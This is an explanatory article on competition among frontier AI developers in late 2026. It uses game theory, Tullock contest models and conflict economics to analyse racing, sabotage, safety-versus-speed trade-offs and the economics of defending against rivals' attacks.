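# Competition among AI developers: racing, sabotage and mutual conflict

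## What AI developers compete for and three ways to spend on it

AI developers are the companies that train large general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots, coding tools and software agents. A fairly small group, nearly all in the United States and China, works at the frontier, meaning the best performance reached so far. They compete for researchers, chips, electricity, knowledge of how to train models, and customers. Each also needs the trust of the public and of governments that could restrain it. A developer can spend money on its own systems, on protecting them, or on making a competitor worse off.

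*Sabotage in contests* (Chowdhury and Gurtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, defines a contest as a situation in which people spend resources they cannot get back to win a prize. AI development largely fits this definition. A developer that rents chips for a training run pays the bill whether or not the model sells. But a data centre keeps some of its value even if its owner falls behind, and many customers go on paying the second-best firm.

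### The developers in late 2026

OpenAI set off the commercial boom four years ago with ChatGPT. Its closest rival is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. According to Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian retelling of an article in The Economist, OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, almost three times Anthropic's figure. Then coding agents overtook chatbots as the main source of revenue. Goldman Sachs forecasts $53 billion for Anthropic in 2026, well above OpenAI's expected $35 billion. Both numbers need some care because Goldman is the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale and the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes every sale through its cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out the intermediaries' share.

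In November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange, and was valued at about $2 trillion that day (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own listing in June.

The other large American developers came to AI from other businesses. Google runs a cloud service and sells the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains models, and the rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, the maker of Grok. Microsoft and Amazon mainly rent out computing power, but *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes both moving into making their own models. Microsoft and Google also design their own chips, which compete with those of their supplier Nvidia.

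The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and Baidu. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. These developers have far fewer chips than their American competitors. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

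These companies have financial ties to one another. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX's AI business, for up to $120.5 billion under terms that run into 2029. A firm that cripples a rival may therefore harm its own customer or investment. At the price of the share sale, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were worth more than $100 billion each.

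### What each resource does for a developer

AI developers compete for computing power, or compute, which Epoch AI concludes is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Developers need compute to train models and run them for customers, but most of what they spend on it goes to experiments, because a new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's future purchase and lease commitments at roughly $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing power and other infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. Chips also need electricity and a grid connection, and whoever controls these can sell or withhold them.

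How much a developer gets out of its chips depends on its researchers. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, and one at DeepSeek between $100,000 and $200,000. Hiring a researcher can also matter because it takes that person away from a competitor.

Rivals can copy knowledge of training methods while the owner still has it, which isn't true of chips or people. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several other developers followed within months, some with a fraction of the training compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying closes a tenfold gap in compute, partly because developers with more compute also learn from those with less. But knowledge may matter more once models do much of the research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the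 document Anthropic filed before selling shares, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as using its models to build better ones, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If Anthropic is right, a small lead in knowledge could grow by itself. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from using models this way were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

Customers provide revenue, and their use of a product provides data for improving it, but they can leave quickly. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that many of its large clients have no long-term contract. A rival can therefore do real damage by legitimately winning over a few customers.

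Reputation affects a developer's access to all the other resources, since it influences who will buy from the developer, work for it or regulate it. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage the risks of its models could hurt its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its risk factors.

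### A contested frontier on top of concentrated inputs

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the best count of which developers are ahead. OECD economists draw a line through the best model performance available at each price and count the developers with models on that line. There were two three years ago and there are eight now, including both technology giants and specialised newcomers. A developer usually stays on the line for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the price of a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%.

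The eight are not necessarily equal in ability, because a cheap model of middling ability can be on the line if nothing better costs as little. The measure therefore mixes developers who lead on ability with developers who lead on price. Epoch AI similarly observes that Chinese developers may be aiming for a different balance of ability and cheapness, and that different labs "might not even be 'racing' toward the same thing at all". Before calling two developers rivals, it is worth checking that they want the same customers or inputs.

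Still, other evidence fits the OECD's picture of short leads. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in Hindi, counts twelve major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, or one every three or four days. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in the lead but warned that the lead could be brief. At the end of November, users of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) links the change to Gemini 4 Neon, which Google sells for 25% less than Claude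 Opus 5.5. OpenRouter is only one platform, however, and Anthropic still received 55% of large companies' spending on access to models, compared with Google's 9%.

There is much less movement further up the supply chain. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most models, in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that large incumbents have the means and the motive to stifle competition through their control of computing, data, models and distribution. Anthropic similarly told investors that the cloud companies that supply it could favour their own models in price, placement or access to computing capacity. None of this proves that suppliers do so, but it suggests looking for such conduct among them, since a developer can respond to a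 rival's better model by improving its own, but has no quick way to respond to a supplier that refuses to serve it.

### Production, defence and disruption

Production is spending that would be worthwhile even if it did not harm rivals. Research, training runs and data centres normally count as production, as do most price cuts and most hiring.

Defence is spending, such as on guards and background checks, that is worthwhile only because others might copy, steal from or attack the spender. According to its filing, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic faces state-backed hackers, employees under pressure to hand over secrets, and people who might take a job under a false identity to get at its models. Defence also supports production because, as Corrigan notes, a firm has less reason to develop something new when competitors can easily copy it.

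Disruption is spending that benefits a developer only because it leaves a rival worse off. The most obvious form is sabotage, which Chowdhury and Gurtler define as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. Less overtly, a developer can practice denial, buying or holding a resource mainly to keep a rival from using it, or it can make a rival's inputs, access or compliance more expensive than its own.

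These kinds of spending lead to three possible outcomes for a pair of rivals. In racing, both spend on production, and possibly on defence, but neither spends on disrupting the other. In one-sided sabotage, only one spends on disruption. In mutual conflict, both do. The same two companies can be in different states over different resources, for instance racing to build data centres while fighting each other in court.

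Game theory can help predict which outcome to expect. A game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's result depends on what all of them chose. That result is called the player's payoff, and here it is measured in money. As an invented example, suppose that developers A and B would each earn $500 million if both only built their own products. Either can also run a campaign to disrupt the other, which costs the attacker $100 million and moves $200 million of profit from the victim to the attacker. Each cell of the table shows A's payoff first, in millions of dollars.

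| | B only builds | B also disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| **A only builds** | 500, 500 | 300, 600 |
| **A also disrupts** | 600, 300 | 400, 400 |

If B only builds, A gets $500 million by only building and $600 million by also disrupting. If B disrupts, A gets $300 million by only building and $400 million by also disrupting. Disrupting is A's dominant strategy because it is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both disrupt and each gets $400 million. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer the top left cell, where both only build, but it is not an equilibrium because either could gain another $100 million by disrupting. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

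If the cost of disruption rises from $100 million to $250 million, to allow for fines, lawsuits and employees who quit in disgust, a lone attacker gets 450, less than the 500 it would get if neither side attacked. A victim that hits back gets 250, less than the 300 it would get if it kept building. Building is now dominant for both, so they race. If the higher cost applies only to B, perhaps because B's home courts are stricter, A attacks and B does not retaliate. This one-sided sabotage leaves A with 600 and B with 300.

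So changing only the cost of an attack produces all three outcomes in the same game. The attacker compares its own gain with its own cost. The victim's loss matters only to the extent that it becomes the attacker's profit, so an attack that ruins a rival without bringing the attacker any business isn't worth its cost. In real contests, however, the gain from an attack usually depends on what the other side is doing, and then a player may have no dominant strategy.

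### Sorting a move

Companies do not label their spending as disruption, so an outsider has to sort it. The order of the questions matters.

1. Would the move pay if rivals were unaffected? If it would, it is production, however much the rivals in fact suffer.
2. If it would not, does it pay because it prevents a loss that others would cause the spender by copying, theft or attack? Then it is defence.
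3. If it does not pay for that reason either, does it pay because it harms a rival? Then it is disruption.

A move that fits none of these was a mistake, or the company had reasons other than money.

"Unaffected" is best read as meaning that rivals keep their means of competing: their staff, chips, knowledge and reputation, and the prices they could charge before. If it meant that they kept every customer, almost no product would pass the first question, because a better model nearly always takes business from somebody. Under the narrower reading, a better model is still profitable but a smear campaign isn't. The classification also depends on what the company expected when it made the decision, so a training run that fails still counts as production.

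Theft is harder to classify. A thief profits from what it learns even if the victim never notices, so theft does not count as disruption under the first question. The test depends on where the gain comes from, not on whether the act is legal or decent. Theft still needs its own name because the victim loses its lead even though it keeps the knowledge, and because so much defence exists to stop it.

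Many moves are mixed. Imagine a developer that spends $300 million to train a model and release it as open-weight. It earns $200 million from support contracts and from customers who pay it to run the model, which leaves a loss of $100 million. But the free model also forces a rival that sells access to a comparable closed model to cut its prices. The rival then has less to spend on its next model, and the developer expects to win $150 million of business from it as a result. The expected total of $350 million exceeds the $300 million cost, so the developer releases the model.

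If the rival's prices stayed where they were, the owner would expect the release to earn $200 million, less than its $300 million cost, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is also no, because the release prevents no copying, theft or attack (it gives the model away to anyone who wants a copy). The release is worthwhile only because the owner gains from the rival's weakness, so it is disruption. It may still be lawful, and customers will enjoy it. Only $100 million of the cost counts as spending on disruption, because the model's own earnings cover the other $200 million. If the owner had expected the release to earn $320 million by itself, the same release would have been production, even though the rival's prices would have fallen just as far.

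People tend to misapply these labels in two ways. One is to call every gain at a rival's expense sabotage. OpenAI told investors in November that its sales to businesses had doubled in a quarter, which Minval Politika partly credits to discounts meant to make its products more attractive than Anthropic's. Anthropic presumably lost some orders. But if OpenAI still makes money on the discounted sales, it benefits whether or not Anthropic ends up weaker, so the discounts are production. They would look more like sabotage if OpenAI were selling below cost and counting on Anthropic to run short of money. Sales could have doubled in either case.

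The other mistake is to infer intent from effect. Open-weight models do put pressure on the prices of closed ones, according to the OECD, and Yeni Şafak reports that Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. That doesn't show that Moonshot or anyone else releases models in order to hurt Anthropic. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in 2024, one of his reasons was that outside developers would improve Meta's own models, which is a production motive. His statement isn't conclusive, since a company that intended disruption would be unlikely to announce it. A lack of harm doesn't rule out intent either, because a failed attack on a rival is still disruption. Better evidence of intent would be a forecast, made before the release, in which the model loses money unless a competitor has to cut its prices.

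## Working out how hard rivals race when none can attack

If developers can spend money only on production, and so cannot steal from or damage one another, how much each spends depends on the size of the prize, the number of rivals, and how much extra effort improves the odds of winning. This case comes first because an attack makes sense only if the attacker would gain more from it than from racing.

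### The Tullock contest

Economists usually calculate this with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, give it for any number of contestants. If developer i spends xᵢ, its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

Its payoff is this chance multiplied by the value of the prize, V, minus xᵢ, which it pays whether or not it wins. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. If A spends 10% more than B, A wins 52% of the time when r is 1, 55% when r is 2 and 72% when r is 10. As r grows without limit, the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches 100%.

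According to He and colleagues, only this formula meets three fairly natural conditions. Spending more must always improve a contestant's chances, the odds between two contestants must not depend on a third, and multiplying everyone's spending by the same number must not change anyone's chances. The last condition explains why races are wasteful, since developers who all double their budgets spend more money without becoming more likely to win.

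To find the equilibrium for n identical developers, suppose that each rival spends y and consider what one more dollar does for a developer that spends x. It raises the expected prize by

V · r · xʳ⁻¹ · (n − 1)yʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ)²

The developer keeps spending until this equals one dollar. Since the developers are identical, x equals y in equilibrium, and the expression shrinks to r(n − 1)V/(n²x). Setting it equal to 1 gives

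x = r(n − 1)V / n²

for each developer, or r(n − 1)V/n for all of them together. Each wins one time in n, so on average it keeps V/n − x. This is zero or more only if r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and 1.25 for five. Above that limit the formula no longer holds, because a developer that expected to lose money would spend nothing instead.

Here are the results for a prize of $100 billion.

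| Rivals | Decisiveness (r) | Each spends | Total spending | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $25bn | $50bn | $25bn |
| 5 | 1 | $16bn | $80bn | $4bn |
| 2 | 2 | $50bn | $100bn | nothing |

The first row can be checked by changing A's spending while B's stays at $25 billion. If A goes from $25 billion to $30 billion, it wins 54.5% of the time and keeps $24.5 billion on average, which is less than before. If A cuts its spending to $20 billion, it keeps $24.4 billion on average. Both developers would be better off spending only $12.5 billion each, since each would still win half the time. But either could then gain by spending more.

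With five rivals, each spends less, but the total rises from half the value of the prize to four fifths of it. When r = 2, two rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. If a third identical rival joined them, the formula would give a total of $133 billion spent to win $100 billion, so they could not all expect to break even.

V is the difference in value between winning and losing. If the winner gets $100 billion but the loser keeps a business worth $40 billion, V is $60 billion and each rival spends $15 billion. Coming second in AI still pays, so using the whole market's value as V overstates how hard it is rational to race.

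Decisiveness is harder to judge. Rivals quickly followed OpenAI's o1, which suggests a low r, but r would be much higher if models came to do most of the research.

### Patent races, followers and leaders

Tullock's formula doesn't include time, yet AI developers often want to be first. According to He and colleagues, Baye and Hoppe (2003) found conditions under which patent races and other innovation contests are equivalent to Tullock's contest. In the standard case, each developer's spending gives it a steady daily chance of a breakthrough. If A's chance is 2% and B's is 1%, A will be first about two times in three, whenever the first breakthrough comes. A's chance of winning is its share of the combined daily chance, just as in the formula.

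The same reasoning applies if each training run is like a lottery draw and the best model wins. A developer that pays for 20 of 50 equally promising runs has a 40% chance of producing the best model. In a patent race, unlike in the simple contest, more total spending also brings the breakthrough forward, and an earlier prize is worth more.

Developers are rarely equal, and a gap between them usually weakens the race. Suppose that r is 1, the prize is worth $100 billion, and A would win three times out of four if both spent the same. In equilibrium each spends $18.75 billion, compared with $25 billion if they were equals. Both spend less because an extra dollar gains them less when A will probably win anyway.

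B still keeps $6.25 billion on average, so it stays in. If r were 2, the same calculation would put B's spending at $37.5 billion for a one-in-four chance of $100 billion, so B would do better to give up. Even then, A couldn't cut its spending to almost nothing, because B would come back.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the study of discouraged followers to 1980s patent-race models, in which firms watch each other's progress. These models also allow leapfrogging, which gives a follower a reason to continue. Leads at the AI frontier are short, so discouragement is probably weak there. It should matter more for a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips.

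### When safety competes with speed

A developer can also spend money on safety, but doing so can make it lose the race. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the usual starting point for studying this trade-off. In their model, each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A higher safety level lowers the team's performance. The team with the highest performance always wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is one minus its safety level.

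Suppose A's capability is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, and both think losing is as bad as a disaster. B has no reason to be careful, so it drops its safety to zero. A can keep its safety level just under 0.1 and still stay ahead, so A wins and the chance of disaster is about 90%. If A's lead were 0.5, A could bring that chance down to about 50%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk that it brings a catastrophe, which the paper calls doom.

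More firms make this race riskier. If more firms share the same total industry resources, a larger part of those resources goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. A firm without rivals gains from speed only by getting the prize earlier, whereas a firm with four rivals can also beat them to the prize.

The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI, and above it they race even though they expect a net loss. In an invented example where the risk of doom is fixed at 40%, AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner and doom costs every firm $50 billion. With n equal firms, each expects 60/n − 20 billion dollars, which is a gain of $10 billion with two firms, nothing with three, and a loss of $5 billion with four.

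The fourth firm doesn't quit because the other three would carry on, leaving it with a 40% chance of losing $50 billion. That is an expected loss of $20 billion, compared with $5 billion if it stays in the race. Dziuda gives the same reason in a 2026 account by UChicago Harris, her university's policy school, saying that doom hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. *The Suicide Region*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, concludes that such a race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability that would take.

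In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes doom less likely below the critical market size and more likely above it. This is probably because richer firms will have AGI soon anyway. Below the critical size, firms expect to gain from AGI and hurry partly to have it sooner. Richer firms gain less from hurrying, so they can put more into safety. Above the critical size, firms expect to lose from AGI, and the wish to delay it is one of the few things holding them back. Richer firms can't delay it for long, so that restraint weakens while the urge to beat the others remains.

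A limit on chips could therefore make a race between two firms more dangerous and a race between ten firms safer. Predicting which effect it would have on the AI industry would require knowing the value of the prize and the likelihood and severity of doom, and nobody has good figures for these.

The effect of more rivals also depends on the model. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the least careful player alone determines the risk of catastrophe, and a Tullock contest decides who wins. A single developer would be fairly safe. Two are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the loss, and further players reduce recklessness. With n players, the gain from being slightly more reckless is proportional to (n − 1)/n². This term, which also appears in the spending formula, falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. Adding a second developer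 increases the danger in both models, but the effect of adding a sixth differs between them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of rivalry. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of new models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Ending competition for the prize, while leaving the labs' other incentives unchanged, would remove over 90% of that difference in risk. Rivalry's share falls to 65% when Gan averages the results of removing the model's two causes of haste in either order.

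These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and then set the strength of the contest so that labs would race that fast. The calculation shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

The two models also differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that a credible commitment to move slowly should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

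Safety work does not always have to slow a lab down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a lab that moves computing power from serving customers to safety work. In the baseline, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability, though customers get less service.

Firms may slow down even without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the better firm's AI gets further ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader gets a certain distance ahead and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern is an equilibrium,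 so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can also cause delay because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments for free.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In every round, each participant chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Each participant got 2 points if both chose Unsafe, compared with 1 if both chose Safe.

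The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

This game is as decisive as a contest can be, because the smallest lead wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% and an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once takes a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the full 100-point prize, for an average of about 99 points.

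The data did not support the main predictions that the two researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

Its clearest result is that people copied their opponents. Among participants who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that position mattered is weaker. When both had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among participants who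 had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again. The study therefore gives better evidence that people take risks in response to an opponent's risky choices than that they do so because they are behind.

The participants also were not running companies, and they risked only their own points, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's.

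### What rivals know about each other

Participants in the experiment could see their opponent's position and past moves. AI developers often have to guess these things, and it isn't obvious that knowing them would make developers race more safely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that when rivals are hostile enough, the danger rises as teams learn about their own and each other's capability.

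Emery-Xu, Park and Trager re-examined this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their 2022 draft, knowing where rivals stand has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect dominates when even the smallest lead is enough to win, as in the 2016 model. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners helps less, and most teams other than close rivals invest more in safety. Public knowledge is then often safer than secrecy. The draft also cites work showing that followers who don't know how far ahead their rivals are try harder than followers who know they are behind.

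Decisiveness therefore makes a race more dangerous in most cases, and it also determines whether publishing test results calms the rivals or provokes them.

Developers may also want to know whether a rival has really slowed down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, they consider firms that can stop for good but learn of each other's stop only after a delay. If the news travels very slowly, stopping first is so unattractive that both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels fast enough, both eventually stop, though each is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. A firm that strongly suspects its rival will never stop has little reason to stop either.

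### What a pure race leaves out

In all these models, a developer can affect its rivals only by trying harder to win or by risking a disaster that hits everyone. Developers can't copy each other's work, take away each other's chips or damage each other's reputations, so they have no reason to spend anything on defence.

This is a large omission because the Tullock formula depends on relative effort. If r = 1 and both rivals spend $25 billion, A can raise its chance of winning from one half to two thirds by doubling its spending to $50 billion. A could also reach two thirds by damaging B enough to make B's $25 billion only as effective as $12.5 billion. In a pure race, A can reach two thirds only by spending the extra $25 billion, even if the damage would have cost far less.

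## Adding theft, attack and defence to the calculation

When rivals can steal or attack, a developer keeps only the part of its output that it can protect. Economists who study conflict therefore drop the usual assumption that the law secures property at no cost. They assume instead that money spent on taking or guarding things could otherwise go to production.

### Production against fighting

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant divides its effort between producing and fighting. AI developers can sue one another, so they don't live in anarchy, but a court in one country may have little power over a thief in another.

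Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) set out a simple version of Hirshleifer's model in *Economics of Conflict*. Two players each split resources R between production and arms. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and Tullock's formula determines who gets it, with arms in place of effort. If the players are identical, each spends rR/(r + 1) on arms and ends up with R/(r + 1), where r is the decisiveness. With $10 billion each and r = 1, each spends $5 billion on arms and ends up with $5 billion. If r is 3, each spends $7.5 billion on arms and ends up with $2.5 billion.

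Each player would have $10 billion if neither armed, but that isn't an equilibrium because, under Tullock's formula, a player facing an unarmed opponent can take the whole pot with a tiny amount of arms.

Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone earns enough to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, instead treats each side as a group whose members have to be willing to fight, and finds that production and fighting can coexist even when decisiveness is high, although the balance becomes easier to upset. Hausken's model seems to describe a company better, because the employees who carry out an attack risk prosecution and receive only a small part of the gain.

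Hirshleifer also noticed that the poorer side tends to devote a larger share of its resources to fighting, which he called the paradox of power. Suppose that A has $14 billion, B has $6 billion, both are equally productive and r is 1. In equilibrium each spends $5 billion on arms, which is 36% of A's resources and 83% of B's. They produce $10 billion with what remains, and each expects to get $5 billion, so A does no better than B despite being richer. The result is this extreme only because the model adds the two outputs together. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the result need not hold when production is more complicated.

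### When neither, one or both sides arm

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), Stergios Skaperdas shows that conflict is not the necessary outcome even of a single encounter, and that cooperation is compatible with one side dominating the other. Tullock's formula hides these possibilities because it makes the first dollar of arms so powerful. Another common formula makes A's share depend on the difference between A's arms, a, and B's arms, b:

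A's share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

Here k measures how effective arms are, and the first dollar changes little if k is small.

In an invented example, partners A and B have $10 billion each. A produces two dollars of output for every dollar it spends on production, and B produces one. If neither armed, they would produce $30 billion and share it equally. A gives up twice as much output as B for each dollar it spends on arms, so B is the first to find arming worthwhile. The table gives the equilibrium for three values of k, with money in billions of dollars.

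| k | A's arms | B's arms | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.4 | 10 | 15.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5 | 10 |

In the middle row, B takes 61% of the output and A does not arm. Another dollar spent on arms would win A about 61 cents of the output but cost it 78 cents of its share of production. A is dominated because it is good at producing, which fits Skaperdas's finding that power is inversely related to resources when resources are valued by their productivity.

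The three rows resemble racing, one-sided sabotage and mutual conflict. But arms in this model both protect a player's own output and take the other's, so two armed players might be at war or might only be protecting what they have produced.

### Weapons and fortifications

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, remove this ambiguity by separating offensive weapons from fortifications. They focus on a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on weapons and property is fully secure. For AI developers, this would mean racing and spending on defence but not on attack.

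Grossman's *Fifty-Four Forty or Fight* later found three possible equilibria for two states that dispute a territory: an unfortified border, a fortified but peaceful border, and armed conflict. The first corresponds to racing without defence and the second to racing with it. Whether states can credibly agree to leave a border unfortified depends on how effective each one's arms spending is compared with the other's, and on how much they worry about the cost of future wars.

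### Calculating whether defence stops an attack

A simplified version of Grossman and Kim's distinction is enough to calculate when defence works. Suppose that a developer owns something worth V, such as the profit it expects from a group of customers. It first spends h on defence. A rival sees this, spends g on an attack and takes the share

tg / (h + tg)

where t is the effectiveness of attack relative to defence. If t is 1, equal spending splits the asset equally. If t is 0.2, the attacker has to spend $5 to match $1 of defence.

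The attacker's payoff is Vtg/(h + tg) − g. One more dollar of attack brings it

Vth / (h + tg)²

The first dollar, spent when g is zero, brings in tV/h. If h is at least tV, even that dollar earns back no more than it cost, so the rival stays away. If h is lower, the attacker spends until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which gives

g = (√(tVh) − h) / t

The owner can work this out in advance. If it allows the attack, it keeps the share √(h/(tV)), and its payoff after paying for defence is

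√(Vh/t) − h

This is highest when h = V/(4t), and the owner then nets V/(4t) as well.

That amount of defence fails to stop the attack only if t is above 1/2. If t is 1/2 or less, every extra dollar of defence up to tV saves the owner at least a dollar. The owner therefore spends tV, nobody attacks, and the owner nets (1 − t)V. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, for an asset worth $10 billion.

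| t | Defence | Attack | Owner nets | Attacker nets | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

When t is 1, stopping the attack would cost $10 billion, the whole value of the asset. The owner does better to spend $2.5 billion and lose half the asset. When t is 2, the owner spends even less, because defence achieves so little. A low security budget can therefore mean either that the owner has little to fear or that it has partly given up on defence.

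If two rivals each own such an asset, the same calculation applies in both directions. If t is 0.2 for both, neither attacks and each nets $8 billion. If t is 1 for both, they attack each other, and each spends a total of $5 billion on defence and attack and nets $5 billion. This is mutual conflict if the attacks do damage. If t is 1 for A's attacks on B but 0.2 for B's attacks on A, only A attacks. A then nets $10.5 billion, more than it would if neither could attack, and B nets $2.5 billion.

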